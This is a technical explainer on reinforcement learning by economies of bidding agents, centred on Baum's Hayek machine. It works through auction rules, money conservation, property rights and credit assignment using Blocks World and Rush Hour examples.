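# Auctioning the right to act: reinforcement learning by an economy of agents

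## What is an economy of agents, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An economy of agents is a reinforcement learner in which many small programs, called agents, compete to choose each action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, ordinarily a single one, learns from a numerical reward how to act in an environment. At each step the agents bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder takes its action and pays the agent that acted before it. New money is supposed to enter only as reward from the environment, so in the long run an agent can make money only by collecting reward or by creating situations that other agents will pay for.

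*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) introduced the best-known early example, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied a theory built on a different kind of auction, and *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports on such an economy with language models as the bidders. In most of these systems, agents bid for only one thing, which *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes as the "right to act and collect reward". The hard question is when agents that each pursue their own profit will together earn as much reward as possible for the whole system.

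Most writing on reinforcement learning uses "agent" for the entire learner. In an economy of agents, each part of the learner is an agent, with a rule for what it does and a rule for what it bids, and the whole is called a society. Chang and colleagues call the parts primitives.

### A corridor with one reward

Chain, one of the test tasks in Chang and colleagues, is small enough to work through by hand. It has six positions in a row, s₀ to s₅. The learner starts at s₀ and moves one place left or right at each step. Entering s₅ earns a reward of 0.8 and ends the attempt. There are no other rewards, and the attempt ends after 20 steps if the learner hasn't reached s₅.

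The positions are the states of this task, the two moves are its actions, and the 0.8 is its reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy here is obviously to keep going right, but to say "best" in general we need a score. The usual one is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, taking five steps right gives the reward of 0.8 on the fifth step, after four steps of delay, so the return is 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.525. A step left, and an extra step right to make up for it, would reduce the return to about 0.425.

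The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Going right at s₄ has a Q-value of 0.8, because the reward comes immediately. Going right at s₃ has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and going right at s₂, s₁ and s₀ has Q-values of 0.648, 0.583 and 0.525. Going left at s₄ has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, because it leads to s₃, where the best action has a Q-value of 0.72. (These figures ignore the 20-step limit, which would make Q-values depend on the time remaining.) A learner with a correct table of Q-values doesn't need to plan, because it can just take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

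The calculation just made, backwards from the goal, is an instance of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over the states the action might lead to (in Chain there is only one). So an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

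### Who earned the 0.8?

A learner begins with none of these numbers, so it wanders. Suppose it goes right twice, left once, and then right four times, and receives a single reward of 0.8 at the end. It made seven moves, one of them in the wrong direction. If the reward is split equally among the moves, the step left gets about 0.11, the same as the step that reached the goal, and the learner has some reason to go left again.

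Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a later reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) treat it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They note that when feedback is late and noisy, good decisions are hard to tell from good luck. Crediting the most recent actions can also be wrong. In one of their toy problems, the learner chooses between two actions at every state, but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward, even though later choices are closer to the reward.

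Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised the problem in 1961. He asked whether, if winning a game of chess involves a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit (quoted in Miller and Drexler, *Markets and Computation*, 1988). Minsky thought that learning this way would take fantastically long on complex problems.

The Bellman equation lets a learner evaluate an action without waiting for the final reward. Going right at s₄ is easy to evaluate because the reward follows immediately. Once the learner has a value for s₄, it can evaluate going right at s₃ by looking one step ahead, and so on back down the corridor. An economy can pass these values back as payments. An agent that expects to collect 0.8 by acting at s₄ has reason to pay for the right to act there, and its payment goes to the agent that moved from s₃ to s₄.

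### One objective or many

Ordinarily in reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses all the actions, and training adjusts all its parameters to raise the expected return. Chang and colleagues compare this with a command economy, where a central authority directs production and distributes the proceeds. Their society of agents resembles a market economy, because each agent has its own payoff, which is not the society's return.

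For Chain a society needs only two agents, one that moves left and one that moves right. Each state goes up for auction. The winner acts on the state, keeps any reward, and sells the resulting state to whoever wins the next auction. (The same agent may win twice running, in which case it pays itself.) What winning is worth to agent i, its valuation, is therefore

vᵢ(s) = r(s, i) + γ × (winning bid at s′)

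and its payoff is that valuation minus the price it paid. If the winning bid at s₄ is 0.8, then the agent that moves right from s₃ has a valuation of 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That is also the Q-value of moving right from s₃. Put Q-values in place of bids and the valuation formula turns into the Bellman equation. Yet the agent needs to know only what it paid, what it collected and what the next buyer offered. It can learn from those figures without tracing the attempt back to its start or forward to its end.

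Calling these programs self-interested does not mean that they want anything. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, each agent's bidding rule is a small neural network, and training adjusts it to raise that agent's own payoff. In the basic market of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the agents are fixed programs that do not learn individually. Only their wealth changes, and since an agent cannot bid more than it has, agents that have done well have more influence over what happens next.

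Chang and colleagues argue that parts of a system with separate objectives could learn in parallel, and more independently than parameters that all serve one objective. Qi and colleagues object to central orchestrators because every decision has to pass through the orchestrator and the burden of coordination grows with the number of agents. These arguments support using a market in some places more strongly than using one everywhere. Miller and Drexler point out that trade has overheads in accounting and negotiation, which is why human economies contain firms that run internally on instructions. They expected computational markets to contain some centrally directed parts too.

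A market of this kind can also be badly designed. If the society dropped the payments between agents and let each one keep only the reward it collected itself, the agent that moved from s₃ to s₄ would earn nothing and get no signal that the move was useful. Miller and Drexler argue that simple programs have no moral claim to autonomy, so leaving decisions to them makes sense only if prices lead them to choices that serve the general interest.

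The design problem is to set the auction and payment rules so that, when every agent does the best it can for itself, the resulting sequence of winners is the best policy for the society. Chang and colleagues, following an observation of Baum's, reduce this to finding rules under which it is in each agent's interest to bid the Q-value of its own action. If every agent does so, the highest bidder in each state is the agent with the best action there, and the society behaves optimally.

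### Bids, prices and equilibria

An auction needs one rule for who wins and another for what the winner pays. Garg's lecture notes, *Networks and Markets*, give an example with bids of 10, 15 and 12. The bidder who offered 15 wins in both kinds of auction that matter here. That bidder pays 15 in a first-price auction and 12, the second-highest bid, in a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey.

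*Mechanism Design Basics* (Goldner, 2023) defines a bidder's valuation as the most it would willingly pay. A bidder with a valuation of 20 who wins at a price of 12 gains 8. In an auction for a painting, each bidder might arrive with a valuation already in mind. In a society of agents, however, a bidder's valuation depends on what others will bid in the next auction, and their bids depend on the auction after that. This is a large part of why these systems are difficult to analyse.

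In a first-price auction, a bidder with a valuation of 20 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 20. It does better to bid less, but how much less depends on its rivals. If the highest rival bid is 12, its best bid is just over 12, and if the highest rival bid is 15, its best bid is just over 15. The bidder therefore has no dominant strategy, which is a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding, which means bidding exactly one's valuation, is a dominant strategy. If the highest rival bid is 12, the bidder pays 12 whether it bids 13 or 20, and if the highest rival bid is 25, it is better off losing.

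Drexler and Miller (1988) faced the same choice when they designed an auction for processor time in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*. They argued that first-price bidding rewards a program for guessing the next-highest bid, which doesn't help the system, while second-price bidding rewards it for estimating what the processor time is worth to it. They chose a variant of the second-price rule.

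The last term is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. This is a weaker condition than having a dominant strategy, since each agent's choice need only be best against the others' current choices, and it allows some poor outcomes. Chang and colleagues give the example of two agents in a second-price auction with valuations of 1 and 2. The first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins, pays 0 and gains 1, the most it can get. The second could win only by bidding over 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the agent with the lower valuation gets to act. The first agent would have done equally well with an honest bid of 1, so it has no incentive to switch to one. A designer who has shown that a good equilibrium exists therefore still can't assume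 that the agents will reach it.

### Where the idea came from

Minsky's 1980s book *The Society of Mind* described a mind as a great many small agents, each mindless by itself. John Holland's bucket brigade of 1985 added prices. Its agents were condition-and-action rules that bid from a running balance, and each winner's bid went to the rules that had been active one step earlier and had set the stage for it. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's scheme did not conserve money, so money could come from nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber had fixed this in 1987 with a family of systems in which total credit stayed constant except for outside reward and consumption. Miller and Drexler came to agent economies through the management of large computer systems. They proposed "agoric" software, named from the Greek word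 for a marketplace, in which programs would buy and sell processor time, storage and services, and they saw that dividing the profits of a joint product was the same problem as Minsky's credit problem. Baum's Hayek machine then combined the auction with strict property rights, and the market price of using an agent came to estimate the future reward from using it.

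## How does the Hayek machine decide who acts and who is paid?

Baum's Hayek machine went through at least four versions between 1996 and 2000. The auction stayed much the same, but the agents' programming language changed. Hayek1 used simple condition-and-action rules. Hayek2 used an assembler-like language that worked badly and that people couldn't read. Hayek3 used Lisp-style nested expressions, and Hayek4 used rules for rewriting strings of symbols. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes Hayek3, with pseudocode, in enough detail to follow the money through a whole puzzle.

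The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template. The learner has to copy its colours, in order, onto the second stack by moving one block at a time among the three non-template stacks, and then signal that it has finished. A correct copy of a template n blocks high earns a reward of n, and nothing else earns a reward.

An agent consists of two expressions and a balance of money. The first is a program that can contain dozens of moves, such as picking up the top block of one stack and dropping it on another. The second computes a number from the position of the blocks.

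### One auction

At the start of an auction, each agent runs its program on a copy of the current position and then applies its second expression to the result. The number that comes out serves as its estimate of what the resulting position is worth. The agent then bids

bid = min(estimate, wealth)

so it can't promise money that it doesn't have. The highest bidder wins. It pays its full bid to the winner of the previous auction, makes its moves on the real puzzle and collects any reward they earn. When the next auction ends, it receives the full bid of the new winner. This is a first-price auction. The first winner in a puzzle has no predecessor to pay, and in the pseudocode its bid goes to the world, which means that the money leaves the economy.

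The basic market of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, from a quarter of a century later, runs the same cycle with the same cap on bids, but its agents bid directly from what they observe, without a trial run. The trial run needs an exact simulator of the environment, which is available for a puzzle inside a computer but not for a robot in a warehouse. In the pseudocode, the winner doesn't repeat its moves, because the system replaces the current position with the one that the winner's trial run produced. Where a simulator exists, the auction is also a search, in which perhaps a thousand agents each try a different sequence of moves and the system picks the one whose result has the highest estimate.

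Between auctions, the last winner owns the puzzle, and it doesn't have to sell. If it outbids everyone else in the next auction, it pays itself, so keeping the puzzle costs nothing. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see a risk that owners will refuse to sell, and suggest charging the owner a small rent at each step, a fixed fraction of its wealth. Hayek3 charges no rent, but it limits the number of moves, after which the puzzle ends without a reward. An owner that keeps the puzzle without solving it therefore loses both the reward and the price another agent would have paid.

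### Where the number comes from

In Holland's bucket brigade, greater wealth made an agent bid more. The Hayek machine treats wealth and bid as separate quantities, and its versions differ in how an agent sets its bid.

The 1996 machine attached a price to each agent and, according to *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, learned partly by refining these price estimates. In Baum's 1999 version, as Kwee and colleagues describe it, the current owner of the right to act computed a minimum price for that right and sold it to the highest bidder. When Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4, they gave each agent one stored number as its bid and a pattern that determines where it may act. A Hayek3 agent instead computes a new bid for every position, so it can bid low at the beginning of a puzzle and high near the end.

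Because bids are stored, a new agent needs a first bid. Kwee and colleagues use what they call an ε-bid scheme, in which a new agent always wins because it bids a small amount ε more than the best incumbent. The newcomer then pays almost what the incumbent would have paid, and it makes money only if its action leads to something more valuable. This fits the 1996 paper's claim that new agents can enter the market only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors.

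Letting every newcomer win can disrupt agents that already work well together. Kwee and colleagues started one economy with five agents, installed by hand, that together can solve any Blocks World problem, and the economy worked reliably. When they turned on births, with mutation still off, progress became much slower, probably because the newcomers kept winning auctions and interrupting the solution.

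A new agent in Hayek3 inherits its parent's expressions with a mutation, and it wins only if its own estimate is the highest. Bad new agents still win fairly often. Baum and Durdanovic report that the average reward during training was lower than the established population could have earned alone, because new agents frequently caused failures. An operator could recover the better performance at any time by pausing the creation of new agents.

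### The accounts of one solved puzzle

Number the winning bids in one puzzle b₁, b₂, … up to the last, b_T, and call the reward that follows each one r₁, r₂, … r_T. The profit of winner t has the same form as an agent's payoff in Chain, with γ = 1 because each payment reaches the seller in full:

profitₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁ − bₜ

Nobody buys a finished puzzle, so the last winner receives no further bid. Now add up the profits of all the winners. Every bid from b₂ to b_T appears twice, as income for one winner and as an expense for the next, and cancels. What remains is

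total profit = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) − b₁

The society's profit is therefore the reward it earned minus the first bid, regardless of the bids in between. This calculation leaves out the small tax on computation and the payments from agents to their creators.

Baum and Durdanovic recorded the bids for one solution of puzzle 20 in Rush Hour, a commercial game in which the player slides cars back and forth on a six-by-six grid until a marked car can drive out of the exit. Random search needed 13,532 moves to solve this puzzle, which made it the thirteenth easiest of the 40 in the set. Baum and Durdanovic therefore set the reward for a full solution at 13. Four agents solved it in five auctions. The profits in the last column are calculated from the recorded bids and reward.

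| Auction | Winner | Pays | Reward | Receives from next winner | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.749 | 0 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.369 | 0 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.208 | 0 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.741 | 0 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | A1198 | 13.853 | 13 | 0 | −0.853 |
| Total | | 50.920 | 13 | 44.171 | 6.251 |

The total matches the identity, since 13 − 6.749 = 6.251. More than 50 units changed hands to distribute a reward of 13.

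A1198 won the last two auctions, so it paid its final bid of 13.853 to itself. Leaving that payment out, it bought the puzzle for 13.741 and received 13 for solving it, a loss of 0.741. The three agents before it made a total of 6.992, of which 6.251 was new money from the environment and 0.741 came from A1198's savings. An agent that overbids in this economy gives some of its own money to the agents before it. A1198 could afford to do this because it was making money on other puzzles.

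### Why bids have to rise

Only the last auction in this solution brought in a reward, so each earlier winner's profit is the next winning bid minus its own bid. An agent that works in the middle of such chains can survive one bad sale, but it stays solvent only if, on average, the agents that follow it bid more than it does. Baum and Durdanovic make this a condition for any stable set of agents, both in the Hayek machine and in classifier systems such as Holland's.

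The condition conflicts with the way a programmer would naturally write rules, which is to use high bids to give some rules priority over others. Suppose a delivery robot has a low-bidding rule for driving on and a high-bidding rule that overrides it to stop for obstacles. Once an obstacle has gone, the driving rule takes over again, so the stopping rule has paid a high price and received a low one. After enough obstacles, the stopping rule goes broke, even if it has prevented many collisions.

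Many programs that a person could write in these languages would collapse financially in the same way. Holland's rule language can express any computation, but Baum and Durdanovic say it isn't clear that it still can when the rules also have to stay solvent. They say this is why Hayek1 solved large Blocks World problems only when it received intermediate rewards for partial progress. Such rewards help because a positive rₜ in the profit formula can make up for a fall in the next bid.

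In Hayek3, bids can rise along a chain because each agent computes its bid from the position. When Baum and Durdanovic gave the agents a built-in function that counts the correctly placed blocks, the bids in successful populations came to be roughly

A × (number of correct blocks) + B

with A and B nearly constant for each agent. Most agents were "stackers", which add blocks to the copy and which had similar values of A and small or negative values of B. A few "cleaners", with a positive B, remove blocks from the copy. At the start of a puzzle the second stack usually has a wrong block low down, so few blocks count as correct and all bids are low. B then decides the auction, and a cleaner wins. After the wrong blocks have gone, the stacker that adds the most correct blocks has the highest estimate, and bids go up as the copy grows. When the copy is complete, a third type of agent with a slightly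 higher B than the stackers wins and declares the puzzle finished.

Bids can also rise when each agent has only one fixed bid, if different agents act at different stages. Kwee and colleagues show an eleven-move solution to a problem with a four-block template. The winning bid was 7.78 for the first three moves, 8.07 for the next seven and 35.80 for the last, which completed the copy.

### How bids come to estimate future reward

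An agent loses money when it bids more than it goes on to collect, and an agent that loses money on average eventually disappears. This limits how much agents can bid. But in a first-price auction, an agent profits by bidding below that limit, as A1006 did when it paid 9.208 for a position that it sold for 13.741.

Competition from similar agents pushes bids up. Suppose a mutant of A1006 makes the same moves but bids 10. It wins in A1006's place, sells the result for the same 13.741, and still makes a profit of 3.741. A second mutant could then outbid the first by bidding 11. Each increase also raises the income of A1011, the previous seller, so a mutant of A1011 can now profitably bid more than A1011 did. The reward at the end of a chain therefore raises prices further back, one auction at a time. This resembles the backward calculation of Q-values in the corridor, but it depends on a supply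 of rivals, so an agent that does something no other agent can do may keep underbidding for a long time.

The training records fit this account. In a typical Rush Hour run, the average last bid closely matched the average reward, while the first bid was lower. When the agents failed to solve a puzzle, the bids stayed low throughout. In Blocks World, the agents began solving puzzles effectively when the first and last bids separated, which meant that bids had started to differ between positions near the goal and positions far from it. By the accounting identity, the average reward minus the average first bid is the money the economy gains per puzzle before tax.

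Competition can eliminate that gap. Kwee and colleagues ran their version on a small maze with a fixed reward of 100. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents and then fell to eight, all of which ended up bidding 100. Every winner then pays 100 and receives 100, so nobody makes a profit. Selection was not the only cause, because they had also added an update from standard reinforcement learning that adjusts each agent's bid directly. The agents' wealth ranged from about 104 to 951, reflecting what each had earned before the bids converged.

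### Birth, capital and removal

This competition depends on new agents. In each Hayek3 auction, every agent whose wealth is more than ten times the standard start-up capital creates a child, a mutated copy of itself, and pays the child's start-up capital from its own wealth. A birth therefore moves money from one agent to another without creating any. Kwee and colleagues use a similar threshold, a wealth of 1,000 where the reward is 100. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give each new agent an allowance but don't specify who pays for it.

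Baum and Durdanovic set the start-up capital equal to the largest reward that a run could offer, so that every new agent can afford any bid that could be rational. In a run with templates of up to 200 blocks, a child therefore starts with 200, and its parent needs more than 2,000 to create it. Since most agents that fall below their initial capital don't survive, the wealth cap rarely limits a sensible bid. It mainly prevents wild bids of more than the largest possible reward.

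The parent gets a return on its investment. After each puzzle, an agent that has made a profit pays its creator one-tenth of it, plus a small constant sum. If this rule had applied alone to the Rush Hour solution, A1006 would have owed about 0.453 on its profit of 4.533, and A1198, with a net loss, would have owed no share. Varying the fraction between zero and a quarter made little difference to performance. At one-half, Baum and Durdanovic had the impression that too much money went into creating new agents, which slowed the system down, but they had no statistically significant evidence for it. (The printed pseudocode is careless about this step. Read literally, it adds an agent's gain to its wealth twice, so their description in words is the better guide.)

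Agents also pay a tax on each instruction they run, set at one millionth of a unit in the best runs. At that rate, a million instructions cost as much as the reward for a one-block puzzle. The tax favors agents that reach the same result with less computing, but rates above a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction drained money so quickly that the economy couldn't get started.

An agent whose wealth falls below its initial capital is removed, and its remaining money returns to its creator. The pseudocode exempts agents with living children. A new agent starts with exactly its initial capital, so if it executes some instructions in its first puzzle and wins nothing, the tax alone is enough to get it removed. The rule also protects the parent, which gets back nearly all of its 200 when a child never wins, and usually some of it when a child wins with a bad bid. Kwee and colleagues instead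 remove an agent only after it has been inactive for about 100 puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version, used for Rush Hour and other puzzles, in which specialised "creation agents" produce all the new agents. Creation agents never bid, and their only income is a share of their descendants' profits, so the economy rewards good agent design as well as good moves. To test whether the creation agents had learned anything, Baum and Durdanovic ran a control in Blocks World that replaced each newly designed agent with a random mutant. The version that kept the designs performed 30% to 50% better after a week. But designing agents took so much computing time that the simpler system, in which agents just copy themselves with mutations, did equally well.

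### Starting with no money

Baum and Durdanovic wrote the first agent, called Seed, by hand, because the economy could not start if every birth needed capital and all capital came from past rewards. Seed has no wealth and never bids. It only creates children with random programs.

At first the start-up capital is zero, so agents can create others without having earned anything. No agent has any money, so every bid is zero, and in the pseudocode the first agent examined wins the auction. During this period the system presents only one-block puzzles, which a random program has some chance of solving. Eventually one of Seed's descendants solves one and collects the reward, the first money in the economy. The start-up capital then rises above zero, and from then on an agent has to earn money before it can create another.

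## Why should conserved money and property rights make private profit serve the whole?

The payment rules of the Hayek machine rest on an argument about what an agent has to do to get rich. Baum and Durdanovic give it four premises:

- Everything has an owner.
- Trades between agents are voluntary.
- Trades conserve money, so what one agent pays, another receives.
- Agents are rational, in the limited sense that they accept only trades on which they profit.

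If money is conserved and property rights are enforced, a new agent should be able to earn money only by increasing the total that the world pays to the society. An agent that accepts bad trades loses its money to the others and goes broke, so the agents that survive in the long run should be those that work together to extract reward.

The Hayek machine meets the first two premises by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time. Property rights mean that only the owner may act on the world and collect its reward, and that the owner can refuse to sell.

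Conservation matters because payments between agents then cancel. Leaving aside taxes and the first bid, the agents' profits add up to the reward, so when a newcomer joins,

newcomer's profit + change in everyone else's profit = change in reward

If no other agent ends up poorer, a new agent can't earn more than it adds to the reward. Voluntary trade is supposed to keep the others from ending up poorer, since an agent can refuse any trade that would cost it money.

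Baum and Durdanovic cite Baum's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (1998) for these principles. In it, Baum presents a formal result about agents that are rational but may have limited computing power. He calls the result "analogous to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics" in the abstract, which a reading group reproduced in the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence (Take Two)* (2008).

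The economists' theorem applies to competitive markets in which everything is for sale, buyers and sellers are well informed, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and nobody's actions directly affect third parties. In equilibrium, such a market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. That standard is weak for a human society, because it permits extreme inequality, but it is stronger for Baum's agents, for which only money counts. If some change would raise the total reward, the agents could divide the extra money so that all of them gained. When no such change is left, the agents are therefore earning as much reward as they can together.

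### Payday without an owner

Holland's classifier systems let many agents be active at once, and those active when a reward arrives usually share it. Baum and Durdanovic object that no agent then clearly owns the reward. The result can be a tragedy of the commons, as when herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding one more animal.

Suppose two agents finish a task that pays 12 and take 6 each. A third agent becomes active just before the payout, and its moves spoil the solution often enough to lower the average reward by 3. It still collects a third of the remaining 9, minus whatever it paid to become active. Other agents like it can then join too.

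| Freeloaders | Average reward | Share of each active agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three freeloaders makes money by joining, and once all three have joined, the society has lost three-quarters of its reward. No agent has created money, since the shares in every row add up to the reward. The first freeloader's 3 comes from the two workers, which lose 3 each without having agreed to it.

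Under single ownership, a freeloader would have to buy the world before the reward is paid. It could collect only 9, while an agent that finishes the task properly could collect 12 and can afford to bid more. If a rival bids more than 9, the freeloader can outbid it only at a loss.

An agent can also profit by theft, even when money is conserved. Kwee and colleagues suggest that the Hayek machine differs in this respect from PSALM3, one of Schmidhuber's money-conserving systems of 1987. PSALM3 did not strictly enforce property rights, so its agents could steal money from one another and use it for a while in ways that did not help the system.

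Baum and Durdanovic apply the same diagnosis to natural ecologies and to artificial-life programs such as Tierra, in which self-copying programs compete for computer time. In an ecology, a predator takes what its prey has accumulated without paying for it. They argue that such systems evolve complex behaviour but not accurate credit assignment. Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) gives the example of a box full of algae and fish, which will solve only a narrow set of problems for an outsider and will mostly not respond to the outsider's reward.

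### Runs that broke the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran economies in which one of the rules failed, sometimes by accident. More than once, a bug let agents create money. The system immediately learned to exploit the bug, and the agents stopped cooperating on the puzzles. The same thing happened when new agents received their start-up money from outside the economy instead of from a parent.

Reckless newcomers are one way this could happen. Suppose each newcomer arrives with 200 from outside, and some bid all of it for worthless positions. The agent that acted just before such a newcomer receives 200, more than it could earn by solving most puzzles, without doing anything useful. Selection then favours agents that sell to newcomers. If a parent provides the 200 instead, the sale only moves money from the parent to the seller, and a parent with reckless children soon can't afford more.

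The economy of language models that Qi and colleagues built seems to work despite breaking this rule. Every new agent starts with a fixed balance that the algorithm doesn't deduct from a parent, yet the society improved with training. As a safeguard, if an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the survivors' earlier balances and repeats the task, so nobody keeps what the bankrupt agent paid out in that attempt. Outside funding may be tolerable if little of it can reach other agents.

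A Hayek economy also fails when its agents lose money too quickly. When the tax on computation was too high, the population collapsed to essentially random agents. Qi and colleagues, who charge every agent a periodic rent, found a milder effect on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered average accuracy from 43.9% to 41.8%, and accuracy in the best run from 57% to 47%. Cutting rewards to a fifth, which also leaves the agents with less money, lowered the average to 39.0%, and quadrupling rewards lowered it to 40.9%. These results are consistent with the Hayek runs, because the effect of a drain depends on how much the agents earn, and agents in the two economies earn very different amounts.

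Baum and Durdanovic broke property rights by making each agent win the auction with a probability proportional to its bid, as some researchers on classifier systems had recommended. The runs were otherwise identical to Hayek. If two agents bid 10 and 2, the one that bid 2 wins one time in six, and the owner has to accept 2 for something that another agent would have bought for 10. An owner also can no longer guarantee that it keeps the world. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the built-in function that counts correct blocks, and they made no progress on Rubik's cube. With the same function and the normal auction, Hayek3 solved 100-block problems almost every time.

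That is a huge difference, but the lottery both breaks property rights and makes the society choose worse actions. Hayek3 had about a thousand stackers with similar bidding rules, and a lottery often gives the world to one that has found a mediocre move instead of the best one. Long solutions suffer most, because even if the best agent won 90% of the auctions, a hundred such wins in a row would happen only about once in 38,000 attempts. A society could fail for this reason alone, even if its incentives were not distorted. One could separate the two effects by training agents under the lottery and then testing them in a normal auction.

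So the failed runs are decent evidence that the Hayek machine needs its rules, although Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for how much created money it could have withstood. The rules may not be enough, however. Kwee and colleagues kept them in their rebuilt version, which typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks, no better than the lottery runs. They suspected it was unstable, and said that keeping a Hayek machine stable was still something of an art.

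### When refusing bad trades is not enough

The argument also has a gap even when every rule holds, because voluntary trade protects an agent from a bad sale but not from a rival that takes its place.

The mutant of A1006 that bids 10 in the Rush Hour solution still sells the result for 13.741, making a profit of 3.741. That profit and the extra 0.792 that the previous seller receives come entirely out of the 4.533 that A1006 would have made. The world still pays 13 for the puzzle, so the mutant has earned money without adding to the reward.

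A worse agent could also get in this way. Suppose a newcomer's moves lead to a position that sells for only 12, and that these prices reflect what the positions are worth. The newcomer bids 10 and makes a profit of 2, but the society gets a position worth 12 instead of one worth 13.741. A1006 could keep the newcomer out by bidding 12.50 and still make money.

But rationality, as Baum and Durdanovic define it here, only requires an agent to refuse losing trades. Their conclusion also requires agents to pursue profitable trades, raising their bids until competition removes the profit. A newcomer must then pay the full value of the incumbent's move, so it can profit only by making a better one. The welfare theorem assumes such competition. In the Hayek machine, it has to come from rival mutants, and where there are none, worse agents can get in.

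### Can selection supply the rationality?

In the *Manifesto*, Baum separated his theorem about rational agents from a conjecture about evolution. The conjecture was that an economy could start with agents that know too little to be rational and still learn to handle complex environments in a feasible amount of time. He supported it with two working systems but did not prove it.

The reading group at the Emergent Epistemology Salon noticed that an agent needs both knowledge of the problem and "business sense", so selection has to find both at once. A brilliant insight can disappear from the economy because the agent that has it sells it for less than the computing cost. The group also worried about charlatans, and asked whether it is easier to invent economically viable fusion power or to defraud investors with a false claim to have done it. A Hayek3 agent could be a charlatan by producing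 positions that score well on the next bidder's formula but are no closer to a solution. The buyers eventually go broke, but the charlatan keeps their money and can carry on as long as mutation supplies new buyers with the same weakness.

Qi and colleagues have proved a theorem about selection itself. In their economy an agent's bid never changes, and a newcomer's bid exceeds the best competing bid by at most a small amount, ε_max. Take a situation x that keeps coming up. Let V*(x) be the most that any eligible agent could collect on average by acting there, including the next winner's payment. Let β(x) be the highest bid among the agents that win there again and again and never go bankrupt. Under the theorem's assumptions,

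V*(x) − ε_max ≤ β(x) ≤ V*(x)

If acting in x is worth 10 and newcomers raise the bidding by at most 0.5, the highest surviving bid ends up between 9.5 and 10.

The proof has two parts. First, an agent that on average bids more than it collects steadily loses money, so it can't survive forever. Second, if the surviving bids are too low, a good newcomer can enter with a profit margin, which gives it some chance of never going bankrupt. With endlessly many such newcomers, one eventually survives.

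This goes beyond Baum's argument because it doesn't require any agent to be rational, but its assumptions are strong. The payoffs in x must not drift over time, yet they include the next winner's bid, which drifts while the population is still learning. In practice, newcomers that automatically win their first auction keep disturbing prices near the end of a task, so prices may not settle there first and then further back, as one might hope.

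Qi and colleagues also assume that, whenever bids are too low, the next newcomer has some chance of being nearly as good as the best possible agent. This takes for granted the search for good agents, which can be the hardest part in a large space of programs. The theorem also gives no time limit, so "eventually" could mean an impractically long wait.

Even under these assumptions, the surviving bids are accurate for the current market but may be wrong for the task, because V* depends on resale prices. If later agents undervalue a promising position, the move that leads there also has a low V*, and a low bid for that move satisfies the theorem.

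### Improvements that need two newcomers

Baum's argument considers one new agent at a time. Suppose the incumbents earn 10, but the society would earn 20 if a new agent X rearranged the position and a new agent Y finished from there. If X arrives alone, no other agent will pay for the position it creates, so X loses what it paid. If Y arrives alone, the position it can finish from never arises. Neither survives alone, although together they would double the reward.

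The society is then at a local optimum, where adding any single agent wouldn't improve it but a larger change would. Baum and Durdanovic don't claim to rule this out. They argue that without the rules, even a local optimum is unstable, because agents can enter profitably and make the society perform worse. Their programs sometimes got stuck for a related reason. On Rubik's cube, the society improved for a few days and then stopped, because further progress required a single agent with a sequence of moves too long for mutation to find.

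Kwee and colleagues saw a mild case in their small maze, where agents could store one bit of memory. The population converged on a working policy and stayed with it. From some starting conditions, though, this policy began with an unnecessary step in which an agent only set the bit, because the agent that should have moved first had a rule that was too specific. A more general rule would have avoided the step. But an economy of this kind optimises what the environment rewards, and the reward was 100 with or without the extra step, so removing it would have saved only a small tax on computing time.

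### The owner that won't sell

The right to refuse a sale can also stall the whole society. A rational owner sells as soon as a rival offers more than the owner could make by keeping the world. An owner that overestimates its prospects does not sell, and because it pays its bids to itself, it can keep overbidding and lose only its tax. The move limit in Hayek3 ends such a standoff, but many tasks have no natural end.

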